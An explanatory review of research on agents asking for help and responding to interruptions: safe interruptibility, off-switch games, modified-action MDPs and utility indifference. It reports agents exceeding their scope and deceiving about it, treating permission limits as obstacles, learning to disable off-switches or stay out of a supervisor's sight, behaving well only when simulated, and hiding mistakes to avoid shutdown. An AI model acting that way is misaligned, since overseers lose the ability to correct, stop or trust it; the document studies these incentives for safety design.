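An agent that can withdraw its question can ask early without taking up more of the person's time than necessary. But Wang and colleagues show that the option to withdraw can also increase the number of answers people have to give. In one case, it lowers the expected total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75. The agent asks sooner because it no longer has to give up the search when it asks, and the time this saves outweighs the extra answers. A low rate of questions is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent asks well.

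Wang and colleagues also tested their rules on real language-model agents. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, without knowing the delivery deadline. It could ask a simulated manager or search a packet of documents, which might contain the deadline among outdated drafts and requirements for other purchases. The agents recognised all 91 packets that contained the deadline and rejected all 276 that didn't.

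Each group of four agents shared one manager. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches had a high cost, agents following a rule that counted only their own costs never searched and asked 4.0 questions per group. With Wang and colleagues' method, which also counts the delay that agents cause each other, groups searched 3.6 times, asked 3.0 questions and saved 11.2% of the cost on average. The savings varied widely between the ten groups (standard deviation 27.2%).

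In this study, the rules determined when to search and when to ask, and the language models only carried out the steps. The study therefore shows what a good asking policy would do, but not whether training with such a penalty for asking would produce one. The agents also knew exactly what information was missing, whereas models in HIL-BENCH often failed to notice the gap.

### How often deployed agents ask

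In February 2026, Anthropic released a study of how often Claude Code, its programming agent, stops for people, following sessions from beginning to end. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software vendor Cosmic. Another vendor, Darwin AI, reports that Claude most often paused to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), to get diagnostic information (21%), or to clarify a vague request (13%). Many of these pauses were probably a different kind of request from the ones in HIL-BENCH, since an agent that offers a choice isn't necessarily stuck.

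It is hard to tell from the rates whether Claude asked at the right moments. In HIL-BENCH's programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task, the most of the four models in the table above, but only a quarter of them were relevant. How often users interrupt also depends on their habits. The Decoder reports from the same study that new users tend to approve each step beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

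Darwin AI adds that Anthropic trains Claude to recognise its own uncertainty and ask questions, but does not specify whether the training rewards questions, penalises them or simply includes examples of good ones.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks questions. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes results from UnderSpecBench, a test that gives coding agents incomplete instructions. The same model asked the user in 31.8% of cases when it ran in OpenAI's Codex program and in 10.5% when it ran in OpenCode. Since the model was the same, the difference can't come from training. Telling agents that an action would have wide consequences hardly changed how often they went ahead (64.0% and 65.5% of cases). An agent that weighed the harm of a mistake against the downside of asking should have asked more often when the consequences were wide.

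Agents also stop to ask for permission, which they need before acting outside the limits their users have set. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI handed most of these decisions to a second agent. Codex sessions then stopped for a person's approval about 200 times less often than when users approved such actions themselves. This drop came from changing who answers the requests, so it isn't evidence that the agent learned to make fewer.

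There is also evidence that some agents go beyond what they were asked to do. In a post on a study of 20,574 programming sessions, Daniel Vaughan reports that some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it, although this became less common over time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its scope and was deceptive about it. The list is a collection of known incidents, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. Exceeding a task's scope is different from resisting a shutdown, which researchers test separately.

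Only Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI connect this kind of behaviour to a training incentive. They write that the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a permission limit as another obstacle. The same reasoning predicts that a robot will avoid intervention, since stopping for approval delays or prevents the reward. Trębacz and colleagues give this as a reason to leave the approval decision to a separate agent, but they don't test it by training agents with different rewards.

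## Which learning algorithms ignore interventions, and which adapt to them?

Two agents with the same reward and the same supervisor can react differently to interventions because they update their value estimates differently. When a person overrules an agent's action, Q-learning can still learn the policy it would have learned without the person, while Sarsa learns to avoid places where this happens. Researchers have proved both results for small problems with unlimited practice. The proofs cover a person replacing the agent's action, but not a person picking up the robot and moving it. Q-learning also adapts to being moved, unless the designer keeps the move out of its data.

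### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying boxes in is more important, so it earns a higher reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot therefore gets less reward for going out than the designers intended, which gives it an incentive to stay inside and sort.

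Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discount factor is 0.9 and sorting gives a reward of 0.6 per step. Going outside takes one step and earns nothing, and carrying a box in takes another and earns 2. Without interruptions, fetching boxes forever is worth 9.5 and sorting forever is worth 6. If interruptions make the robot come back without a box half the time, fetching is worth only 4.7, so staying inside is the better plan.

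Orseau and Armstrong's idea is to make the interruption look like the robot's own behaviour. The person doesn't lift the robot but switches it for a while to another policy, such as driving back inside. In state s, the robot then takes action a with probability

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

Here π is the robot's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is 1 if the state calls for an interruption, for example when somebody has pressed the stop button, and 0 otherwise. θ is the probability that the robot obeys an interruption.

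Suppose an agent learns while people interrupt it, with θ rising to 1 over time. Its policy is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it would do as well from then on as the best policy for the original task if interruptions stopped. This must hold for every rule about when to interrupt and for every interruption policy. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average shortfall vanish.

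A safely interruptible agent behaves as if each interruption were the last. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of behaviour effective disbelief. They compare it to someone so sure a coin will never land heads that they would bet against heads at any odds.

Sometimes people want an agent to plan around interruptions. If a robot stops for an hour every night at 2 a.m., it should not start a delicate job at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions like this may need a completely different solution.

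### How often an interruption may take effect

When θ is below 1, the robot sometimes ignores the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong allow this because the robot has to explore. If a person always stopped it at the same spot, it would never find out what its other actions do there.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives two schedules that leave enough room for exploration. In the first, after n visits to a state, the agent takes a random action with probability c/√n and obeys an interruption with probability θ = 1 − c′/√n. The second replaces √n with the logarithm of the total number of steps. Both constants are greater than 0 and at most 1. With c′ = 1, a robot on the logarithmic schedule still ignores about one interruption in 14 after a million steps, and one in 21 after a billion.

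A smaller c′ makes the robot more obedient but slows its learning. Suppose a person tries to interrupt the robot every time it visits some state with four possible actions. On the first schedule, if neither the robot's own policy nor the interruption policy favours a given action, the robot tries that action on the nth visit with probability cc′/4n. These probabilities add up to infinity, as the proof requires, but very slowly. With c and c′ both equal to 1, the robot has tried the action fewer than four times on average after a million visits. If c′ is 0.01 instead, there is only about a 4% chance that the robot has tried the action at all.

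For a robot near a cliff, the proof requires the robot to sometimes disobey the person trying to stop it. The proof also assumes that the robot can get from every state to every other state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a fall that the robot can't recover from, although preventing such falls is one of the main reasons for interrupting a robot.

Orseau and Armstrong's second result allows for traps, which are situations an agent can't recover from. They show that an idealised agent, which no computer could run, is safely interruptible in the weaker sense in every deterministic environment that a program can describe. But the definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, so an agent that has fallen off a cliff still meets it by doing as well as any policy could from the bottom.

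### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa doesn't

Suppose the person now switches the warehouse robot to "drive back inside" when it rains, and the learner stores that action. Q-learning correctly learns that driving back without a box gives a reward of 0. Its estimate for carrying a box doesn't change, because the robot carried no box on that trip. When Q-learning updates the value of going outside, it uses the value of the best action available there, which is still carrying a box. The estimate for going outside converges to 9.5, and the robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible whenever it tries every action in every state infinitely often and its exploration fades to zero in the limit.

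Sarsa updates its estimates using the action that the robot carried out, which is "drive back" half the time. If the robot otherwise sorts boxes, being inside is worth 6 and being outside is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Going out takes a step without reward, so it is worth 0.9 × 6.4, or about 5.8. That is less than 6, so the robot stays inside. Sarsa's estimate is accurate, since the robot does earn more by staying inside as long as people keep interrupting it. But Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, because it doesn't learn what would be best without interruptions.

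Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing the next action used in its backup. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, samples that action from the robot's own policy, even when the robot carried out a different one. Safe-Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning.

One can get the same effect by adding a corrective reward to ordinary Sarsa. Rearranging the update shows that the correction has to be

γ [Q(s′, own action) − Q(s′, executed action)].

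In the warehouse, the correction is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The robot receives this amount whenever it goes outside and the person sends it back, to make up for the box it didn't get to carry. Armstrong proposed this kind of compensation for a single interruption before the 2016 paper, and utility indifference builds on the same idea.

### The off-switch gridworld

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested this prediction with neural networks in small grid environments. In one, the agent has to walk through a corridor to a goal, gaining 50 points for reaching it and losing 1 per step. One cell of the corridor interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the attempt ends. The agent can take a detour to a button that disables the interruption.

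After a million training steps, A2C, which is on-policy, had learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, had not.

Rainbow's result depended on two implementation choices. During an interruption, the agent might choose "left" while the environment carries out "up", which leaves the agent where it is. The researchers had to change Rainbow to store "up" instead of "left". They also turned off its multi-step returns, which add up the rewards of several actual steps before using an estimate. These returns include what happens during an interruption, which makes learning partly on-policy.

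In a second environment, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal. It gets a reward of 5 for drinking, but afterwards takes random actions most of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because its backups were computed as if it could still walk straight to the goal. With Sarsa's backup instead, it walked around the whisky. So an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions will leave the off-switch alone, but it will also ignore damage to itself.

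### The next action in the backup

Leike and colleagues attributed these results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this distinction does not correctly separate the algorithms that ignore interventions from those that adapt to them.

A modified-action MDP extends the Markov decision process with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. The agent chooses a virtual policy, and the empirical policy describes what it actually does. The modification can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects an agent's neural network before letting it proceed.

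In an ordinary MDP, the usual learning objectives all lead to the best policy. In a modified-action MDP they come apart:

| Objective | Next action in the backup | Example | Response to modified actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | No backup; compares policies by their total reward | Evolution strategies | Avoids modifications in any way that raises reward |
| Bellman optimality | The action with the highest estimated value | Q-learning | Ignores them |
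| Virtual policy value | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe-Sarsa | Ignores them |
| Empirical policy value | The action the agent carried out | Ordinary Sarsa | Avoids states where they will happen, but ignores them in the current step |

Langlois and Everitt prove that reward maximisation finds the best policy for the environment with its modifications, which follows directly from the definition. They also prove that Bellman optimality and virtual policy value lead to the best policy for the environment without modifications, because P_A doesn't appear in the equations for these two objectives.

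With empirical policy value, the agent's estimates are correct for the modified environment, but it chooses the action with the highest estimate as if it were sure to carry that action out. It can therefore learn to stay out of a supervisor's sight, but not to avoid an action because the supervisor would block it.

This objective can also have no solution. In one of their examples, a supervisor replaces action 3 only if the agent is certain to choose it. If the agent always chooses action 1, action 1 is worth 2 and action 3 is worth 2.8, so the agent should switch to action 3. Once it always chooses action 3, the replacement lowers that action's value to −0.8, so the agent should switch back.

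Virtual Sarsa and ordinary Sarsa are both on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications while ordinary Sarsa avoids them. The difference comes from which action's value each algorithm uses in its backup. Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the predicted values if they try every action in every state infinitely often. Ordinary Sarsa converges under the same conditions if a solution exists.

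To compare the algorithms, the researchers built a test in which an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for completing the task is 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose.

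The table shows the policies that each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs. The average rewards follow from the rules of the test. The last two columns give the results in versions of the two gridworlds.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off-switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
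| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept attempting the exploit even though the supervisor caught them every time. Ordinary Sarsa avoided the supervisor by staying in the simulation. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality, which earns more than completing the task honestly (1.8). Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see from their behaviour that the reward is flawed.

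No algorithm behaved as people would want in both gridworlds. Each algorithm's final policies gave the same results in every run, though the paper gives the number of runs as 15 in one place and 10 in another. Virtual Sarsa's probability of disabling the switch rose again at the end of training, which the researchers attribute to instability caused by a fixed learning rate.

### Overruling an action and moving the agent

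The guarantee for Q-learning assumes that the person intervenes through the robot's own actions, but in the original warehouse example the person carries the robot inside, which none of the robot's actions can do. None of these papers proves what Q-learning does in that case, but one can infer it from the algorithm's update rule.

Suppose the robot is outside and starts to carry a box when it begins to rain. The person picks the robot up and puts it down inside. The learner stores that the robot tried to carry a box, received 0 and ended up inside. This happens on half of all attempts, so the estimated immediate reward for carrying a box settles at 1 instead of 2. Going outside is then worth 5.8 and staying inside is worth 6, the same values as with Sarsa, so Q-learning stays inside and the guarantee fails.

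More generally, suppose that after action a in state s, a person moves the agent to state m with probability p. If the reward for the action stays the same, Q-learning converges to

Q(s, a) = r + γ [(1 − p) × average V(s′) + p V(m)],

where s′ is the state the agent would otherwise have reached. The move raises the value of the action if m is worth more than s′, so the agent may learn to seek it. If m is worth less, the agent may learn to avoid it. This is also how credit flows back through a rescue to the push that sent a mug off the table.

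Langlois and Everitt note that if the learner in the whisky example stored the action the agent chose instead of the one it carried out, the drunken steps would count as part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. Whether the theorem covers an intervention can therefore depend on what the software stores. When an operator steers a robot arm with a mouse, the arm makes movements it could have chosen itself, so the takeover can count as a change of action. But when a person lifts a fallen object back onto the table, they do something the arm can't do, so their help can't count as a change of the arm's action.

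Changing what the agent stores can restore the guarantee. If a push knocks the mug to the floor, the agent can record that result and start a new sequence once the person has put the mug back, so it never stores a step from the floor to the table. Q-learning doesn't need an unbroken sequence because it updates its estimates one step at a time. It then learns what the push would be worth if nobody put the mug back. The agent can even learn about traps, because the person's rescues let it fall into them repeatedly. But it has to spend some steps with the mug on the floor. If the person always picks the mug up at once, the agent keeps its initial guess of what that state is worth.

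This repair would be a mistake for requests, because a request is the agent's own action and is worth choosing for its result. If the software cut the data after every request, the agent would never learn that asking gets it out of a trap.

A penalty for interventions also breaks the guarantee, because the theorems assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action carried out. If the agent loses 1 point of reward whenever a person steps in, as in RLIF, even a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid interventions.

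### Interruptions of other agents

When several agents learn together, interrupting one changes the environment of the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, unless Bob's car is so close behind that braking would be dangerous. Although nobody interrupts Bob's car, its goal is to arrive quickly, and it learns to follow too closely because Adam then doesn't brake.

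Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility can't be used with several learning agents, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. "Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" instead requires that interruptions leave enough exploration and that, for a given state and action, they don't change how an agent updates its estimates.

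Q-learning meets this requirement if each agent learns the value of all the agents' joint actions, but not if each agent sees only its own action. In the proof of the second case, two agents get a reward of 1 when they choose the same one of two options. Interruptions push the first agent toward option 0 and the second toward option 1. The first agent gets less and less reward from option 0 but can't see that interruptions are the reason, so from its point of view the environment has changed.

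The researchers' solution is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to delete those steps from the data. They prove that this works for interruptions that replace actions, but warn in an appendix that it fails if interruptions can take any form. For example, deleting every step that leads to a particular state makes the agent treat that state as unreachable. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

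Deleting interrupted attempts can mislead a learning agent when people step in because an attempt is failing. In the warehouse, the person steps in when it rains, which has nothing to do with whether the robot would have succeeded. The remaining attempts each earned a reward of 2, the true value of carrying a box. But suppose a quick push gets a mug to its coaster 70% of the time and otherwise sends it over the edge, where a person catches it. If the software deletes every attempt that ends in a catch, the quick push appears to work every time. The agent will prefer it to a careful push that works 90% of the time. It hasn't learned to seek the person's help, but it depends on that help and will drop mugs when the person has gone.

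Another proposal, which Leike and colleagues mention, is to continue the attempt in a simulation after an interruption, so that the agent learns from what would have happened.

### Limited practice and neural networks

Real agents don't try every action infinitely often, and a safety filter can keep them from ever trying some. Langlois and Everitt note that even an agent that regularly chooses random actions may not explore enough, because action modification can replace the random actions too. The theorems also describe only the end of learning, so they put no limit on how strongly interruptions can affect behaviour before then.

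Neural networks add another problem because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that a network may fit too closely to the states where interruptions keep putting the agent. They propose training more often on data from long after the last interruption, but they don't test this.

The robot arm that hovers over a slot until an operator inserts the memory card shows the difference between exact and approximate learning. With exact Q-learning and unlimited practice, the arm would learn that it can make the operator's movements itself. Starting them at once would have a value of 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, compared with 0.61 for hovering first, so the arm would have reason to wait only while its estimates were still poor.

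Many current systems don't use Q-learning. They adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when high reward follows them. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple one, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that tended to carry out whichever actions the policy made least likely. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and averaged a reward of 0.55, while Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, a result the researchers left to future work to analyse. Training language models on whole attempts also adjusts the policy directly, so none of these guarantees applies to it.

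An intervention can also harm an agent that has no incentive to seek or avoid it. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to reach a destination through traffic. The drones see only part of their surroundings, so their networks keep a memory of earlier observations. This memory keeps updating while a supervisor steers during an override. The researchers flew each mission twice under the same conditions, once with an override and once without.

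With a standard network, in 23% of the pairs, the mission succeeded without the override but failed with it. Part of the damage came from the drone's memory, since putting the memory from an interrupted flight into an uninterrupted drone increased collisions by 4.6%. A single 20-step override caused 48% of missions to fail, while four 5-step overrides caused about 30% to fail. Resetting the memory when the drone regained control made collisions more frequent, because the drone also lost useful information.

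The researchers then gave the network a signal showing when a supervisor had replaced its action, along with the action the network had proposed. This reduced the share of missions lost to overrides from 23% to 7–14%, depending on the design. When a human operator intervened, the share fell from about 65% to 21–25%, but this test had only one operator and 40 flights per design. All flights were in a simplified two-dimensional simulation.

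Conrad and colleagues did not test whether the drones learned to seek or avoid overrides. Their training gave the drones little opportunity to do so, because the software timed each override at random. But the method would probably not prevent such learning if the drone's behaviour triggered the overrides. Although it leaves overridden steps out of the direct policy updates, its value estimates still include the rewards from the supervisor's actions. As with ordinary Sarsa, a situation in which the supervisor usually rescues the drone would then get a higher value, and the steps leading there could gain credit for it.

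## What do formal models of shutdown say about seeking and avoiding intervention?

Formal models of shutdown leave out learning. They assume that the agent already knows the average value of each of its options and that a person can press its off-switch. They then compare how well the agent does if it leaves the switch alone, disables it or gets the person to press it. In the best-known model, the agent gains from leaving the switch alone because the person knows something the agent doesn't. Other models change the agent's payoffs so that pressing the switch doesn't affect its total payoff, or so that shutdown becomes its goal. People never rescue the agent in these models, so the results apply only partly to robots that get stuck.

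### Why a robot would leave its off-switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that serves a person's interests but isn't sure what they are. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. It can throw them out without asking, which is worth U to the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't.

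A rational person lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Deferring to the person is therefore worth U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, or max(U, 0). In every case this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0, so the same holds on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of acting or stopping, whichever is better. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative.

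Suppose, with invented numbers, that throwing out worthless papers is worth 4 and throwing out papers that matter is worth −6.

| Chance that the papers matter | Throw them out | Ask | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | −4.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last column shows the gain from asking over the better of the other two options, which at 80% is switching off. At 30%, acting is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0, and asking is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The gain of 1.8 is the expected loss that the person prevents. When the chance that the papers matter falls to 10%, that expected loss is smaller, so the gain falls to 0.6.

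So far, asking has carried no penalty. With a penalty of 1 per question, the robot that puts the chance at 30% still gains 0.8 by asking, but the one that puts it at 10% now throws out the papers without asking. A penalty of 1 stops the robot from asking when it puts the chance below 17% or above 75%. Above 75% it switches itself off, which does no harm. A penalty of more than 2.4 stops it from asking at any level of uncertainty.

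*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines the assumptions behind the result of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot serves a person while working out what they want. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. The result assumes that the game is played once, the person is rational and feedback is free. Small changes to any of these assumptions can make the robot stop deferring, but the behaviour that remains may still protect people from the worst outcomes. In the example, if throwing out the wrong papers were worth −60 instead of −6, a robot that put the chance of this at 10% would still ask at a fee of 1, because asking would be worth 2.6 and the best alternative 0.

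### When the person makes mistakes

A robot has less reason to defer to somebody who often decides badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a very young child. The car shouldn't give the child an off-switch, because it knows fairly well what to do and the child doesn't.

They model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. The person allows an action of value U with probability

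1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how unreliable the person is. As β approaches 0, the person becomes perfectly rational, and a very large β amounts to tossing a coin. With β = 4, the person lets the robot throw out worthless papers 73% of the time and papers that matter 18% of the time. The robot that puts the chance at 30% should still ask, since asking is worth 1.7 and acting 1.0. The robot that puts it at 10% should not, because asking is worth 2.5 and acting 3.0.

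When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² × (average slope of the person's choices) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope measures how much more often the person allows an action as the action gets better. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it without regard to U. The robot therefore benefits from deferring when it is unsure about U and the person's choices track U. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect person, and it loses if the person might make a mistake.

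False uncertainty can make a robot less useful, so designers should not simply make robots as uncertain as possible. Suppose that the papers matter in 10% of cases, but the designer makes the robot believe it is 30%. At a fee of 1, the robot now asks every time and gets 2.6 on average, when it would get 3.0 by acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that such losses grow when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot is difficult to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

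Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the special assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors. They treat a person who sometimes decides badly as a rational person who sometimes has the opposite preferences. Five numbers then settle what the robot should do: the probability that the action is good, the average value of a good action, the average value of a bad one, and the probabilities that the person decides correctly in each of these cases. Working from their payoffs, the robot should act without asking when

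p₊ (1 − r₊) e₊ > p₋ r₋ |e₋|.

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of a good and a bad action, e₊ and e₋ are the average values, and r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities that the person decides correctly. The left side is what the person loses by blocking good actions, and the right side is what the person saves by stopping bad ones. (The condition printed in the paper's corollary has a negative term on each side of the sum and could never be met, so it must contain an error.)

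Whether the robot should ask depends on which kind of mistake its supervisor makes, missing bad actions or blocking good ones. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the papers matter. If the person never blocks a good action but catches only half of the bad ones, asking still gains 0.3. If the person catches 95% of the bad ones but also blocks 30% of the good ones, the robot loses 1.08 through needless refusals and saves only 0.57, so it does better by not asking. An overcautious supervisor can therefore give even a helpful robot a reason to avoid supervision, but a careless one can't if the act of asking doesn't itself reduce the payoff.

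### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows and more. In practice, a robot may have information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can then be best for the robot to act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and both share the same payoff.

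In one example, an assistant has a program that would delete some files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of the operating system, and the assistant knows which version the program is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

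If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which program it has. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person says no, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so the person says yes. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one. The person then knows that any question is about the new program, and still says yes only on version 2.0. This plan is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average, and Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well.

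The assistant's questions are informative because it stays silent in some cases. If it could tell the person which program it had, it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. The paper proves more generally that an assistant can always defer without any loss if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing relevant beyond what the person knows.

Between these extremes, the assistant doesn't always defer more when the person knows more. In another version of the example, the computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit, the assistant should always ask. When the person sees the full version number, the best plan is to run one of the two programs without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less. So can letting it send more messages, if it still can't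 communicate everything it knows. In one construction, a single extra message takes the assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring.

These results also qualify the idea that refusing to answer badly posed questions does no harm. If a person infers nothing from the fact that the assistant asked, they can end up worse off with better information. Garber and colleagues point out that the assistant could then have an incentive to leave them less informed.

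Acting without asking serves the person in all these cases because the payoff is the person's own. It becomes a safety problem when the payoff leaves out something the person cares about. Garber and colleagues give this as a reason designers may want to accept a lower payoff in exchange for more deference.

### Repeated questions, wrong beliefs and rivals

An agent that faces the same decision many times learns from the answers. If the person's replies gradually lower the robot's estimate of the chance that papers matter from 30% to 10%, the robot will no longer ask when the fee is 1, though it did before. This is efficient if the estimate is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention that a robot with other ways to learn what the person wants may gain by disabling the off-switch, finding out, and then deciding for itself.

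The robot's estimate may also be wrong from the start. Suppose the papers matter in 30% of cases, but a programming mistake sets the robot's estimate at 1%. It then expects to gain only 0.06 from asking, so even a fee of 0.1 makes it throw out the papers, although the true expected gain is 1.8. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that people should be able to redirect a system even when its code contains errors like this. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that work, suggests relying on one small, verified piece of the program instead of the robot's entire set of beliefs or its reward function.

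Other agents can also reduce the value of waiting for a human's answer. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study whether the willingness to defer survives when several agents interact. To see why it might not, suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival acts while the robot waits and makes the robot's action worthless. At a 30% chance of harm, asking is then worth 1.4 instead of 2.8, which is still better than the 1.0 from acting at once. At a 10% chance of harm, asking is worth 1.8 instead of 3.6, so the robot does better by acting at once, which is worth 3.0.

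### Making the agent indifferent to the button

A different approach keeps the agent's goal the same and adjusts what the agent expects from being shut down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that acts twice. Between the two actions, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't. The simplest design scores the agent on its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and on how well it shuts down if somebody does. Whether the agent seeks or avoids shutdown then depends on how high the score for shutting down is.

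Suppose that normal work is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth h, and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of value to lower this chance to 10%, perhaps by hiding a mistake, or to raise it to 90%, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. It gains by lowering the chance if h is below 7.5 and by raising it if h is above 12.5. Between these values, it gains by doing neither. If the agent has to give up only 0.1 to influence the programmers, this safe range shrinks to between 9.75 and 10.25. A reward for shutdown can therefore lead the agent to avoid or seek intervention, just as a charge for help can. The easier it is for the agent to influence people, the closer the reward has to be to the value of normal work.

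Making an agent exactly indifferent to shutdown at the start isn't enough either, because almost any change in its circumstances will give it a preference. Suppose the agent is indifferent between being shut down and earning 10. If it ranks all outcomes consistently, it must prefer carrying on when its prospects improve to 10.1 and prefer shutdown when they drop to 9.9. It then has a reason to influence the shutdown button if it can do so without giving up too much. Soares and colleagues use the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. This is why agents with ordinary goals tend to care about shutdown even when nobody gives them a goal of self-preservation.

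Utility indifference keeps the balance by recalculating it. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives a correction equal to

(what it expected if nobody pressed the button) − (what it expects from shutting down).

In the example with h = 4, the correction is 6, so the agent expects a total of 10 whether or not anybody presses the button. Preventing or provoking a press now lowers that total to 9. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't accept any loss, however small, to change the probability of a press. The agent still shuts down if the button is pressed, because the correction is the same whatever it does afterwards.

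The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a hypothetical AI system with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. An ordinary system that planned to turn against people would first try to seize the detonator. A system that values being blown up as much as succeeding has no reason to seize it, so the person can still stop the system. The corrections that make Sarsa safely interruptible apply the same principle at every step of learning.

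A drawback of indifference, which follows directly from the proof, is that the agent won't give up anything to make sure that a shutdown works. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent leaves out the code that stops the machines if doing so saves it the slightest effort. It does this however bad it would be for the machines to keep running after a shutdown, because the correction to its utility cancels out the damage.

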